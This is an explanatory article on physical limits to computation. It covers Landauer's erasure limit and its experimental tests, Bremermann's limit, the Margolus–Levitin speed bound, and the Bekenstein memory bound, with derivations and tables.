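# Landauer's Limit and the Other Physical Limits on Computation

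## Landauer's limit: the least heat for erasing a bit

The laws of physics set limits on computation that hold for any computer, whatever its materials or design. The best known is Landauer's limit, the least heat a computer can give off when it erases one bit of information. At room temperature, it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published it in 1961, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*.

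Landauer's limit is the least heat a computer must release to erase a bit. Bremermann's limit and the Margolus–Levitin theorem limit how fast a computer with a given energy can run, and the Bekenstein bound limits how much memory can fit in a computer of a given size and energy.

### Bits, entropy and two kinds of energy

A bit is the unit of information, a choice between two states called 0 and 1. A magnet can store a bit by pointing up or down, and a capacitor can store one by being charged or uncharged. A logical operation is an elementary step on bits, such as NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, or AND, which takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. Erasing a bit means resetting it to a fixed value, so that nobody can recover its earlier value from the computer.

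Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system could be in. For W equally likely states it is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the number of possible states adds k ln 2 to the entropy, however large the system. Dividing an entropy by k ln 2 therefore converts it to bits.

Landauer's limit applies to the energy a computer dissipates, which is the energy it turns into heat and cannot reuse. The limits on speed and memory depend instead on the energy it holds, which is the energy present while it works and need not be used up. A frictionless pendulum holds all its energy as it swings, while a car that brakes to a halt dissipates all its energy of motion. Because these are different quantities, Landauer's limit can't be compared directly with the others, even though both kinds of energy are measured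 in joules.

### From two states to one

Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in one of two valleys separated by a hill. The left valley stands for 0 and the right valley for 1. Erasing the bit means leaving the particle on the right.

Someone who knows where the particle starts can put it in the right-hand valley using no net energy. If it is on the left, they push it over the hill and brake it on the way down, which recovers the energy of the push. If it is on the right, they do nothing. But those are two different routines, and a computer applies the same routine whatever the data. Suppose a single push, without friction, brought the particle to the right-hand valley from either side. Frictionless motion can run backwards, so in reverse the particle would leave one starting point and arrive at two different places, which the laws of mechanics rule out. A single routine for both cases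 therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

The amount follows in five steps.

1. Before the erasure the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each value corresponds to w microscopic states of the device, the device has 2w possible states and an entropy of k ln 2w.
2. After the erasure only the w states of one value remain, and the entropy is k ln w.
3. The device's entropy has fallen by k ln 2.
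4. By the second law of thermodynamics the total entropy of the computer and its surroundings cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.
5. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they take up heat Q. Hence Q is at least kT ln 2.

A gas of one molecule gives the same number. Its pressure at volume V is kT/V. Squeezing it slowly from a whole cylinder into a chosen half takes work equal to the integral of kT/V, which is kT ln 2. Landauer added that his reasoning did not guarantee that any device could reach the minimum.

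At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per bit. It is proportional to the absolute temperature:

| Temperature | Least heat per erased bit | Erasures per joule, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 9.57 × 10^-21 J | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| 300 K | 2.87 × 10^-21 J | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| 77 K (liquid nitrogen) | 7.37 × 10^-22 J | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| 4.2 K (liquid helium) | 4.02 × 10^-23 J | 2.5 × 10^22 |

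The gain from cold is smaller than the table suggests, because someone has to run the refrigerator.

### Which steps cost heat

The mathematician John von Neumann guessed in a 1949 lecture that every elementary operation dissipates kT ln 2 of energy. Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, recalled why the idea seemed natural in the 1950s. A signal must carry an energy of about kT to stand out from thermal noise, and in casual talk at the blackboard people began to treat the energy "associated with" a logic step as energy lost in it. The noise argument is right about the energy a signal must carry, but it doesn't show that this energy must be lost, because a circuit might in principle recover it after using the signal.

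Landauer's own argument puts the cost elsewhere. An operation is logically irreversible if its output does not determine its inputs. NOT is reversible. AND is not, since an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. If the inputs are random and the gate keeps only its output, two bits of entropy go in and 0.81 come out. The surroundings must absorb the missing 1.19 bits, which at 300 K means at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules. (A three-bit example in Landauer's paper loses exactly this much. The paper prints the loss as 1.18 k, which is really the figure in bits; in units of k it is 0.82.)

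*Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011), by Landauer's IBM colleague Charles Bennett, explains that erasing a random bit in the ideal way only moves entropy from the bit to the surroundings, so the total stays the same. Most bits inside a computer are not random, because the program and the input determine them, so their entropy is already zero. A general-purpose reset still releases kT ln 2 of heat for each one, which is wasteful because the bit's own entropy doesn't fall to offset it. Similarly, work is wasted when a gas expands freely into an empty chamber and then has to be compressed back.

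### Computing without erasure

This kind of waste is avoidable, though Landauer at first thought otherwise. He saw that a machine could make every step reversible by saving extra information about its inputs, but he objected that the saved bits would accumulate and the machine would need a fresh supply of zeros to write them on. Preparing those zeros is itself erasure, so the machine would still release the heat, but while loading the program rather than running it.

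Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found the way round. His machine works in three stages:

- it computes the answer and records every step on a history tape;
- it copies the answer onto blank tape, which is a reversible step;
- it runs the first stage backwards, which returns the history tape to blank.

At the end, the reversible machine contains the original input and the answer, and it has erased nothing. It needs moderately more time than an ordinary machine and can need much more memory. An ordinary computation of v steps with an answer of n symbols takes 4v + 4n + 5 steps on the reversible machine, partly because Bennett splits each ordinary step into two simpler ones. The history tape needs v + 1 squares. Breaking a long job into segments and clearing the history after each one shortens that tape, but requires storing some intermediate results.

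The Toffoli gate, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, shows the trick on single bits. It takes three bits a, b and c, leaves a and b alone, and flips c if a and b are both 1. (A three-bit device in Landauer's 1961 paper computes the same function.) With c set to 0, the third output is a AND b:

| a, b | AND alone | Toffoli gate with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
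| 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the four cases have the same entry in the middle column. All four have different entries in the right-hand column, so each entry identifies its inputs, and a second pass through the gate restores them.

Three Toffoli gates can compute a AND b AND d without erasing a bit. They use two blank bits, a scratch bit and an answer bit. The first gate writes a AND b on the scratch bit. The second combines the scratch bit with d and writes the result on the answer bit. The third repeats the first, which returns the scratch bit to 0 so that it can be reused. Two gates would be enough to get the answer, but they would leave a AND b on the scratch bit.

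By 1991 Landauer had accepted the point, writing in *Information Is Physical* that a computer doesn't have to dissipate any minimum energy per step. In most reversible designs, though, heat per step grows with speed. According to Bennett's later notes, the dissipation of a slowly driven machine is proportional to the force that drives it, so it reaches zero only at zero speed. Idealised "ballistic" machines, which compute with colliding hard balls, run at constant speed without loss, but only in perfect isolation from outside noise. Correcting errors also produces heat. Thermal noise flips bits at random, and a machine that corrects the flips collects a random record of where they happened. Clearing that record releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, as does clearing old inputs and answers to reuse the memory.

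### Measuring the limit

For half a century, nobody could measure so little heat. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, measured it using a glass bead two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam that switched between two points 10,000 times a second gave the bead two resting places 0.9 micrometres apart, one for 0 and one for 1. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier between them from more than 8kT to 2.2kT, dragged the bead towards the 1 side with a slowly increasing force, and raised the barrier again. They then calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path. The heat varied widely between runs and was sometimes below Landauer's limit. The average, typically over more than 600 cycles, approached kT ln 2 as the cycles were lengthened to tens of seconds, and for long cycles the excess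 was inversely proportional to the duration.

Even in the best series, the bead reached the correct side in only 90 per cent of cycles or somewhat more, and imperfect erasure has a lower minimum heat. For a success rate r, Bérut and colleagues give this minimum as kT[ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]. At 90 per cent it is 0.37kT, about half the value for full erasure. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), therefore class such work as a test under partial erasure. Their own trap tracked a particle and steered it with electric forces, so they could choose the shape of the energy landscape freely. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) also covers a later trap with two unequal valleys, a case that Landauer had set aside.

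An experiment also supports the other half of Landauer's claim, that steps which erase nothing can dissipate less heat. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites the experiment, in which researchers moved charge through a resistor without losing information and dissipated far less than kT ln 2.

*Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Physics* in 2025) tested a generalised form of Landauer's limit on many quantum particles at once. The team held two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms side by side, 49 micrometres long, with atoms tunnelling between them. They cut the link in about 2 milliseconds and followed the disturbance for up to 65 milliseconds, using the interference pattern that the clouds make when released. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the "system" and the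 rest as its surroundings. In the equation they tested, the system's change in entropy, plus the energy passed to the surroundings divided by their temperature, equals the change in the correlations between the two parts plus a term for how far the surroundings have moved from equilibrium. The data fitted the theory. But nobody erased a bit, and the energy term was small, so the experiment is good evidence for the balance of entropy and energy behind the limit but hardly bears on the figure of kT ln 2.

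Other work aims at usable memory. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current that carries one quantum of magnetic flux, in a niobium film 55 nanometres thick at 4.2 K. The vortex can sit at either of two neighbouring defects in the film. The team pushed it back and forth with an alternating current, tracked it to within about 0.3 nanometres using a magnetic sensor 300 nanometres above it, and calculated the work per cycle from the lag between the push and the movement.

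In the pair of sites that needed the least energy, strong driving took as little as four times Landauer's limit for a full cycle. Slow driving took less than the limit. This breaks no physical law, because an undriven vortex there hopped between its sites thousands of times a second, too often to store anything at that pace. In any case, a steady back-and-forth drive is not an erasure, since it never starts from a random bit. The widely reported figure of about five times the limit, at 150,000 cycles a second, comes from a simulation of true erasure with parameters matched to the measurements. Fridman and colleagues expect about ten times the limit at 250 million cycles a second, a speed they have not tried.

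Five times the limit at 4.2 K is 2.0 × 10^-22 joules, well under the room-temperature limit. But even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 K to 300 K, and it releases all 71 joules into the room. The total heat released per erasure is therefore 1.4 × 10^-20 joules, or five times the limit at 300 K. Real refrigerators need more work. Amir (2026) likewise warned in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* that cooling greatly reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips.

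### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued for years that the standard proofs do not work. In *Waiting for Landauer* (2011), he rejects the assumption, made in step 1 of the derivation above, that uncertainty about a random bit counts as thermodynamic entropy. If a particle is in the left valley but nobody knows it, the usual derivation adds k ln 2 to its entropy because of that ignorance. Norton argues that the particle has only the entropy of a particle confined to one valley, and that what anyone knows about it is irrelevant to heat.

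Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, accepts part of the conclusion by a different argument. If one fixed procedure resets the bit and leaves the surroundings in the same state whatever the bit's old value was, it must create some minimum amount of entropy. If the surroundings may keep a trace of the old value, he finds no minimum. The interesting case is a trace that consists only of a slight difference in heating, but he knows of no procedure that would leave one.

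Norton's more damaging point is that thermal jostling can push any molecular-scale process backwards. He argues that such a process goes forward reliably only if the final state has many more microscopic possibilities than the initial one. Odds of 20 to 1 in favor of going forward require 20 times as many, which means an entropy increase of k ln 20, or about 3k. That is more than four times k ln 2, and it would apply to reversible steps as much as to erasure.

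Wayne Myrvold's *Shakin' All Over* (2020) answers with a proof from statistical mechanics that accounts for fluctuations and does not assume that perfectly reversible processes exist. A letter in Inference (2019) adds that if erasure did not raise entropy elsewhere, a device that sorts molecules could break the second law. Bennett's models also suggest why the dissipation needed for reliability need not occur at every step. In some of them, the machine drifts back and forth along its computation, and a very weak force is enough to make it finish.

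The bead experiments cannot show whether Norton's extra heat is real, because they count only the heat from moving the bead. The laser alone, at its lowest setting of 15 milliwatts, delivers about 0.4 joules in a 27-second cycle, some 10^20 times Landauer's limit. The extra heat, if it is real, would add to the heat of erasure, so kT ln 2 is still safe to use as a lower bound. It would matter more for reversible computing, which aims to run below that bound.

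## Speed limits set by energy: Bremermann's limit and the Margolus–Levitin theorem

Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer can run according to the energy it holds, a restriction separate from Landauer's limit on heat. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, proposed an early limit of this kind in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962). He conjectured that no data-processing system, "whether artificial or living", can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. The mass includes the power supply, and "processing" a bit means sending it over a channel inside the system, for example from a computer's memory to its arithmetic unit.

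The argument has four steps.

1. A computer must store information in something physical, and Bremermann chose energy levels. If the available energy is E and the computer can measure energy to an accuracy of ΔE, there is room for E/ΔE steps of energy.
2. Many small carriers hold more information than one large one. With enough energy for eight steps, a single carrier has nine levels, which is just over three bits. Eight carriers with two levels each hold eight bits. The most that the energy can represent is therefore E/ΔE bits.
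3. The time–energy uncertainty relation is ΔE × Δt ≥ h, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Bremermann took it to mean that measuring an energy to an accuracy of ΔE takes at least a time h/ΔE. The computer can then read at most E/h bits per second.
4. By Einstein's equation, a computer of mass m has no more energy than mc².

The result is mc²/h, or 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram. Bremermann's published figure is equivalent to 2 × 10^50 because he rounded up during the calculation.

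### What was wrong with the argument

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) lists three criticisms. The most serious is that step 3 treats the uncertainty relation as setting a minimum time for measuring energy, a reading that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had refuted in 1961. The ΔE in the relation is the spread of the system's own possible energies, and the relation limits how fast such a system can change.

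The second criticism is that Bremermann counted energy levels, although several distinguishable states can share the same energy. For example, a particle's spin can point up or down, and without a magnetic field the two directions have equal energy, so the spin can store a bit with no energy difference. Landauer made the remaining criticism, that such estimates neglect nonlinear communication channels, where signals do not simply add together as light waves do.

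In *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* (1990), Bekenstein and Schiffer reviewed other derivations of a limit on communication that is also proportional to energy, and nevertheless judged Bremermann's work "vindicated to some extent". They did not extend their review to computation because they thought its relation to communication and storage was too poorly understood.

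### The two bounds that replaced it

A quantum system with one exact energy never changes in a way that a measurement could detect, however large that energy is. Change requires a superposition, a state that combines several energies. The parts of a superposition drift out of phase faster when their energies are further apart.

Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm turned this into a precise bound in 1945. A system whose energy has a standard deviation of ΔE needs at least a time h/4ΔE to reach a distinguishable state. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin added that a system with average energy E above its ground state, the state of lowest energy, needs at least h/4E.

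The Margolus–Levitin theorem is stricter than the Mandelstam–Tamm bound when a system's energy spread exceeds its average energy. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of holding 100 units of energy and otherwise holds none. Its average energy is 1 unit, but its spread is almost 10, so the Mandelstam–Tamm bound alone would allow it to change almost ten times as fast as the Margolus–Levitin theorem does. A larger, rarer energy would widen this gap without limit. The Mandelstam–Tamm bound is stricter when the average exceeds the spread. Both bounds always apply, so the minimum time for a change is at least the longer of the two times they give. Levitin and Tommaso Toffoli later proved, in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009), that this combined bound is tight: for any average and spread, some states come as close to it as one likes.

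The 1998 proof is short. Let the system have energy E_n with probability p_n, counting energy from the ground state.

1. In a time t, the part of the state with energy E_n turns through an angle x_n = 2πE_n t/h, like a clock hand that moves faster the more energy it has.
2. The overlap between the state and its starting point is the sum of p_n(cos x_n − i sin x_n). It is 1 at the start and 0 once the two are distinguishable.
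3. For any x from zero upwards, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Multiplying by p_n and adding up all the parts gives C ≥ 1 − 4Et/h − (2/π)S, where C is the sum of the p_n cos x_n and S is the sum of the p_n sin x_n.
4. An overlap of zero means that C and S are both zero. Then 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/4E.

The two sides of the inequality in step 3 are equal only when x is 0 or π, so to reach the limit exactly, each part of the state must either stay still or make half a turn. Only an equal superposition of the ground state and a state of energy 2E reaches the limit.

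A NOT on a single quantum bit, or qubit, works this way. Lloyd takes a qubit with two energy levels, 0 and 2E. Logical 0 is the sum of the two levels in equal parts, and logical 1 is their difference. A qubit that starts as logical 0 has an average energy of E. After a time h/4E, the phase of the upper level's part has changed by half a turn, which reverses its sign. This turns the sum into the difference, so logical 0 becomes logical 1. With a gap of 6.63 × 10^-24 joules between the levels, the flip takes 5 × 10^-11 seconds. Lloyd notes that quantum logic gates in laboratories already reach this limit, if E counts only the energy of interaction between the qubit and the field that drives it.

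*Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that can reach the limit. It also proves that a system cannot reach the limit if randomness gives it some chance of being in each of its possible states. Thermal noise usually has this effect, so real noise leaves a device slightly short of the limit.

### From one gate to a whole computer

A qubit that flips back and forth visits only two states. A computation usually passes through many, and that is slower. For a system that cycles at a steady rate through N distinguishable states, Margolus and Levitin prove that each step takes at least (N − 1)/N × h/2E:

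| Distinguishable states in the cycle | Shortest time per step | Most steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | h/4E | 4E/h |
| 3 | h/3E | 3E/h |
| 4 | 3h/8E | 2.67E/h |
| very many | h/2E | 2E/h |

Margolus and Levitin use the last row as the limit on a computer's processing rate, which comes to about 3 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule. Lloyd uses the first row for simple gates such as NOT and AND, which gives a limit twice as high. Published limits for the same computer can therefore differ by a factor of two without either being wrong.

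With E = mc², Lloyd's version gives 4mc²/h, or 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second for one kilogram. This is exactly four times Bremermann's rate for the same mass. The two figures are close despite Bremermann's faulty derivation, although he counted bits sent over channels and Lloyd counts logical operations.

A designer can divide a computer's energy among a few fast gates or many slow ones, but the limit on total operations per second is the same. If N gates share energy E equally, each can perform at most 4E/(Nh) operations per second, so together they can perform at most 4E/h. One joule allows a single gate 6 × 10^33 operations per second, or a thousand gates 6 × 10^30 each.

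Margolus and Levitin measure E from the lowest energy the system can reach. The atoms in an ordinary computer stay intact, so it can't use the energy in their mass to compute faster. The value mc² applies only to a machine that could use all its mass-energy to compute. A computer on a moving train has more energy when measured from the platform, but it computes no faster, so the limit uses the energy measured by someone travelling with it.

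### Testing the bounds

Early experiments used systems that had, or behaved as if they had, only two states. Ness, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, tested both bounds on an atom with many available energy levels. A laser trap held the atom, and a pulse as short as 45 nanoseconds put it into a superposition of two internal states that responded differently to the trap's light. In one state, the atom was suddenly off-centre in the trap and began to slide towards the middle. In the other, it stayed put and served as a record of the starting state. A second pulse made the two versions interfere. The strength of the interference gave the overlap between the moving atom and its starting state, and the early part of the signal gave the average energy and the energy spread.

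The team repeated this for 34 combinations of displacement and starting state, averaging over about 20 atoms at a time. All the data obeyed both bounds. In most cases only the Mandelstam–Tamm bound mattered. In a few, where the team had disturbed the atom only slightly, the Mandelstam–Tamm bound was stricter at first and the Margolus–Levitin bound was stricter later. But a slightly disturbed atom never gets near a state that is fully distinguishable from its starting state, so these cases tested an extension of the Margolus–Levitin theorem to partial changes rather than the complete flip that matters for computing.

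Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum highway*, did observe a complete flip, on a superconducting quantum processor. One qubit reached a distinguishable state in about 40 nanoseconds, the minimum for its energy. The team then tested a chain of six qubits and a grid of nine. In the chain, they could change which bound was stricter by adjusting one setting. At the highest setting they reported, the Margolus–Levitin bound became the stricter one after about 7 nanoseconds.

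They also tested a version of the theorem that uses a system's maximum energy instead of its minimum. If a system has a maximum energy, the time it needs to reach a fully distinguishable state is at least h/4 divided by the difference between that maximum and its average energy. A small device with a maximum energy therefore gains no speed from extra energy once its average is more than halfway from the minimum to the maximum.

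All these bounds follow mathematically from quantum mechanics, so a violation would have cast doubt on the measurement or on quantum mechanics. The experiments are more useful for showing how close real systems come to the bounds than for testing the bounds.

### Where the speed limit meets Landauer's limit

Unlike Landauer's limit, the Margolus–Levitin theorem does not depend on temperature, and it concerns the energy a computer holds, which the computer can reuse. In the NOT described above, the flip leaves the qubit's average energy unchanged, so the same energy can drive the next flip.

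Landauer's limit can be compared with the Margolus–Levitin theorem by calculating how fast a gate could switch if it held only kT ln 2 of energy. At 300 K, the maximum rate is four times that energy divided by h, or 1.7 × 10^13 switches per second.

| Temperature | kT ln 2 | Most switches per second with that energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 9.57 × 10^-21 J | 5.8 × 10^13 |
| 300 K | 2.87 × 10^-21 J | 1.7 × 10^13 |
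| 77 K | 7.37 × 10^-22 J | 4.4 × 10^12 |
| 4.2 K | 4.02 × 10^-23 J | 2.4 × 10^11 |

The crossing point matters most for a gate that erases a bit at every step and dissipates all the energy it holds. At room temperature, Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy for such a gate below 1.7 × 10^13 steps per second, and the Margolus–Levitin theorem sets it above that rate. At 5 × 10^9 steps per second, a typical order of magnitude for a processor's clock, the theorem requires 8.3 × 10^-25 joules, about 1/3,500 of kT ln 2.

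Bremermann made a similar comparison in 1962, remarking that Landauer seemed to have left out quantum fluctuations. He put the crossing at a frequency of kT/h, which he gave as 4 × 10^12 per second at 300 K, although the correct value is 6.3 × 10^12. More importantly, he assumed that the computer must dissipate the quantum energy for each bit, which the theorem does not require.

### Does the theorem limit computers?

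The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how often a system can reach a new distinguishable state. Applying this limit to computer operations requires assuming that every logical operation takes the machine to such a state. This is true in a conventional computer, where flipping a bit from 0 to 1 produces a state that a measurement can distinguish from the old one. Levitin thought the limit applied whatever the hardware or software, and is quoted as saying "No system can overcome that limit" in insideHPC's *Physicists assert fundamental physical limit on computer performance* (2009).

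Stephen Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, found a way to avoid the assumption. He started from a design by the physicist Richard Feynman that uses one set of qubits for the data and another as a clock. Exactly one clock qubit is set to 1, and its position records how many gates the machine has applied. The forces between the qubits let the 1 hop forward, which applies the next gate to the data, or backward, which undoes the last one. Mathematically, the machine behaves like a particle moving along a line, and the computation advances as the particle does.

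Jordan starts with a very broad wave instead of a particle at one definite position. For a computation of G gates, the wave is about G positions wide, so the clock is in a superposition of roughly G readings. Normally, some gates would then have already acted before the start. To prevent that, Jordan adds about G idle steps at the beginning, where the clock advances but the data stay the same, and about G more at the end. The wave starts entirely within the first idle stretch and finishes almost entirely within the last, by which time the data contain the answer.

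A broad wave overlaps heavily with itself after moving one position, so it passes through only about three distinguishable states in the whole journey, at the start, middle and end. The machine obeys the Margolus–Levitin theorem, but it performs G operations in the minimum time that the theorem allows for a few changes of state.

A broad, slow wave also has very little energy. If the number of gates grows tenfold, the energy falls a hundredfold and the running time rises a hundredfold. The machine then performs a tenth as many gates per second on a hundredth of the energy, so its speed per joule has risen tenfold. Nothing in the construction stops that ratio from growing indefinitely. The time at which any one gate acts is very uncertain, but the clock keeps all the gates in the right order. The wave spreads as it travels, and in a worked example with 2G idle steps at each end, Jordan calculates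 at least an 88 per cent chance that a final measurement finds every gate complete. (The paper gives the theorem's minimum time as h/2E, twice the correct value for a single flip, but the argument does not depend on the factor of two.)

This refutes the general argument that energy limits computing speed, but it does not produce a one-kilogram computer that beats 4mc²/h. Jordan counts only the energy above the machine's ground state, while Lloyd's figure includes the mass-energy of every part, and the basic design needs a separate clock qubit for every step. The machine also becomes slower in absolute terms as the computation grows. Raising the speed at fixed energy would require ever stronger forces between the qubits, and Jordan leaves open whether a cap on those forces would restore a speed limit. It is also unknown whether such a delicate wave could survive noise and imperfect hardware.

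In *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (2017), Sinitsyn reached a related conclusion with a much smaller example, a single qubit. The qubit can solve a certain problem faster than the limit allows for classical hardware because it can process information in states that are not fully distinguishable. Sinitsyn accepts the limit for computers that save every result in distinguishable states, as present-day chips do. Sebastian Deffner and Steve Campbell also accept Jordan's point that energy alone does not determine computing speed in their review *Quantum speed limits* (2017).

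### Adding size and signal speed

Jordan does not believe computers could be infinitely fast. He said in a NIST news release that more solid limits would come from how densely a computer can pack information and how fast it can send it. If neighbouring qubits are a distance d apart and signals travel no faster than light, a gate between two neighbours takes at least about d/c. At a spacing of 10^-10 metres, roughly the size of an atom, that is 3 × 10^-19 seconds. In a cube of a billion qubits, two typical qubits are about a thousand times further apart, so a gate between them takes about a thousand times longer.

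Such reasoning dates back to Bremermann's paper on his limit, which includes a calculation by W. W. Bledsoe. Bledsoe combined the conjectured limit with the speed of light and the greatest density of ordinary matter on Earth, and concluded that no computer could fetch a bit from memory in less than about 10^-20 seconds.

*Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (Gorelik, 2009) derives a speed limit using gravity instead of the density of ordinary matter. For a processor that performs one operation at a time, more mass permits faster operations, but signals need time to cross the processor, and too much mass in too small a space collapses into a black hole. Together, these constraints limit the processor to about 10^43 operations per second, whatever its mass. This is a rough estimate that relies on Bremermann's reading of the uncertainty relation, and it does not limit the total rate of a parallel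 computer, which can perform many operations at once in different places.

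## Memory limits and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

A computer with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits, so ten switches, which have 1,024 possible states, store ten bits. A computer's greatest possible memory is therefore its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. Lloyd points out that a working computer is in one definite state at each moment, so its entropy is zero. The maximum entropy is calculated from the number of states that a program could have put it in.

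A system with more energy or more room has more possible states. Under the Bekenstein bound, a system of energy E that fits in a sphere of radius R has an entropy of at most 2πkER/(ħc), where ħ is h/2π, so it can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits.

### Lowering a box into a black hole

In 1972 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, then a graduate student, proposed that a black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. If black holes had no entropy, anyone could get rid of entropy by throwing a box of hot gas into one. Under his generalised second law, the total of ordinary and black-hole entropy never falls.

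In 1981 he used this law to derive the bound. The idea is to drop an object into a black hole while adding as little as possible to the hole's mass, and hence to its entropy. Bousso (2018), in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, gives the calculation for a spherical box of energy E and radius R and a much larger hole of mass M. With G for the gravitational constant, it runs as follows:

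1. Lower the box slowly on a rope and let its weight drive a generator. The energy it can still add to the hole shrinks as it descends, and would reach zero at the horizon.
2. The centre of the box can get no closer to the horizon than R before the bottom of the box enters the hole. At that point a fraction Rc²/(4GM) of the energy is left.
3. Let go. The hole's mass grows by ER/(4GM).
4. A black hole's entropy is 4πkGM²/(ħc), so this extra mass raises it by 2πkER/(ħc).
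5. The entropy of the box has disappeared from the outside world. By the generalised second law, the hole must have gained at least as much, so the box had an entropy of at most 2πkER/(ħc).

A black hole with the mass of the Sun would gain only 17 milligrams from a one-kilogram box with a radius of 10 centimetres. A heavier hole would gain less mass, but each milligram would add more entropy, so the hole's mass, M, cancels. G also cancels, leaving a formula that depends only on the box.

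### Does the second law need the bound?

William Unruh and Robert Wald objected in 1982 that the derivation leaves out a quantum effect. An object held still near a horizon is accelerating, and an accelerating object encounters thermal radiation. This radiation is hotter closer to the horizon, so it pushes harder on the bottom of the box than on the top. According to *Demons in Black Hole Thermodynamics* (2021), the box floats where its energy equals that of the radiation it displaces. The generator therefore gets less work out of the descent, and the hole receives more energy than Bekenstein calculated.

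Pelath and Wald, in *Comment on entropy bounds and the generalized second law* (1999), proved that this extra energy protects the second law without any universal entropy bound. They assumed only that no matter has more entropy than unconfined thermal matter of equal energy and volume. Bekenstein replied in *Non-Archimedean character of quantum buoyancy and the generalized second law of thermodynamics* (1999) that buoyancy matters only late in the descent and barely changes the result. The question was still controversial when Bousso reviewed it in *The holographic principle* (2002). By 2018, Bousso agreed with Unruh and Wald that quantum field theory already protects the second law, although the reasons look like a contrived coincidence until one considers gravity.

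The bound could be true even if its derivation fails, so critics also looked for counterexamples. Some empty cavities have slightly negative energy, for which the bound would require an entropy below zero. Bekenstein answered that E must include the walls, whose mass far outweighs the negative energy. But Bousso notes that counting every enclosure makes the bound so loose that hardly any system comes near it.

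Particle species were a harder problem for the bound. Suppose nature had n kinds of otherwise identical photons. A box with one photon of unknown kind would have an entropy of k ln n, which grows with n while the energy stays fixed. For a photon in a sphere one wavelength in radius, the bound is about 57 bits, so roughly 10^17 kinds would violate it. Bekenstein's *How does the entropy/information bound work ?* (2004) cites an argument that so many species would make empty space unstable; if so, the bound holds only because the world has few kinds of particle.

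### Casini's reformulation

Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, solved the species problem by redefining the quantities. In quantum field theory, even empty space fluctuates, and the fluctuations inside any region are correlated with those outside. These correlations give the region infinite entropy even when it is empty. Following earlier work by Donald Marolf, Djordje Minic and Simon Ross, Casini subtracted the entropy of empty space and used the difference, ΔS.

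He also replaces 2πER/(ħc) with a quantity K. For a region on one side of a flat boundary, K is 2π/(ħc) times the sum of each part of the region's energy multiplied by its distance from the boundary. A compact object at distance R then has a K of about 2πER/(ħc).

In units of k, K − ΔS equals the relative entropy, which measures how well someone inside the region could tell its state from empty space. Relative entropy is never negative, which proves that ΔS is at most K.

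Adding more particle species cannot violate this version of the bound. If a particle's K allows 14 bits and there are a thousand possible species, uncertainty about which one is present gives about 10 bits. With a billion species, counting them gives about 30 bits, but ΔS levels off at 14 because fluctuations of all billion species already fill the region, and one more particle is hard to tell from them.

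The drawback is that the bound no longer counts as a new law. Casini concludes that it adds no physical constraint to quantum field theory, and *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) attributes it simply to quantum mechanics and special relativity. It is also harder to interpret as a limit on memory because both sides of the inequality can be negative, as *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) points out.

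Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, tested that interpretation. They analysed messages sent by someone with access to all of space to an accelerating receiver who can see only part of it. Ordinary bits and qubits obeyed the bound, but "zero-bits" did not. Zero-bits are a weaker resource that is enough to check whether a quantum state matches a given one. When Hayden and Wang restricted the sender too, zero-bits also obeyed the bound. A computer that writes and reads its own memory resembles this restricted case, so the bound is a reasonable limit on what it can store.

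Recent proofs concern relative entropy. *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT* (Longo, 2024) proves from general principles that the relative entropy between empty space and a state confined to a region is at most 2πR/(ħc) times the state's energy. This limits how distinguishable the state can be from empty space, which is different from limiting how many bits the region can store. Longo writes that the original bound still lacks a complete, rigorous derivation.

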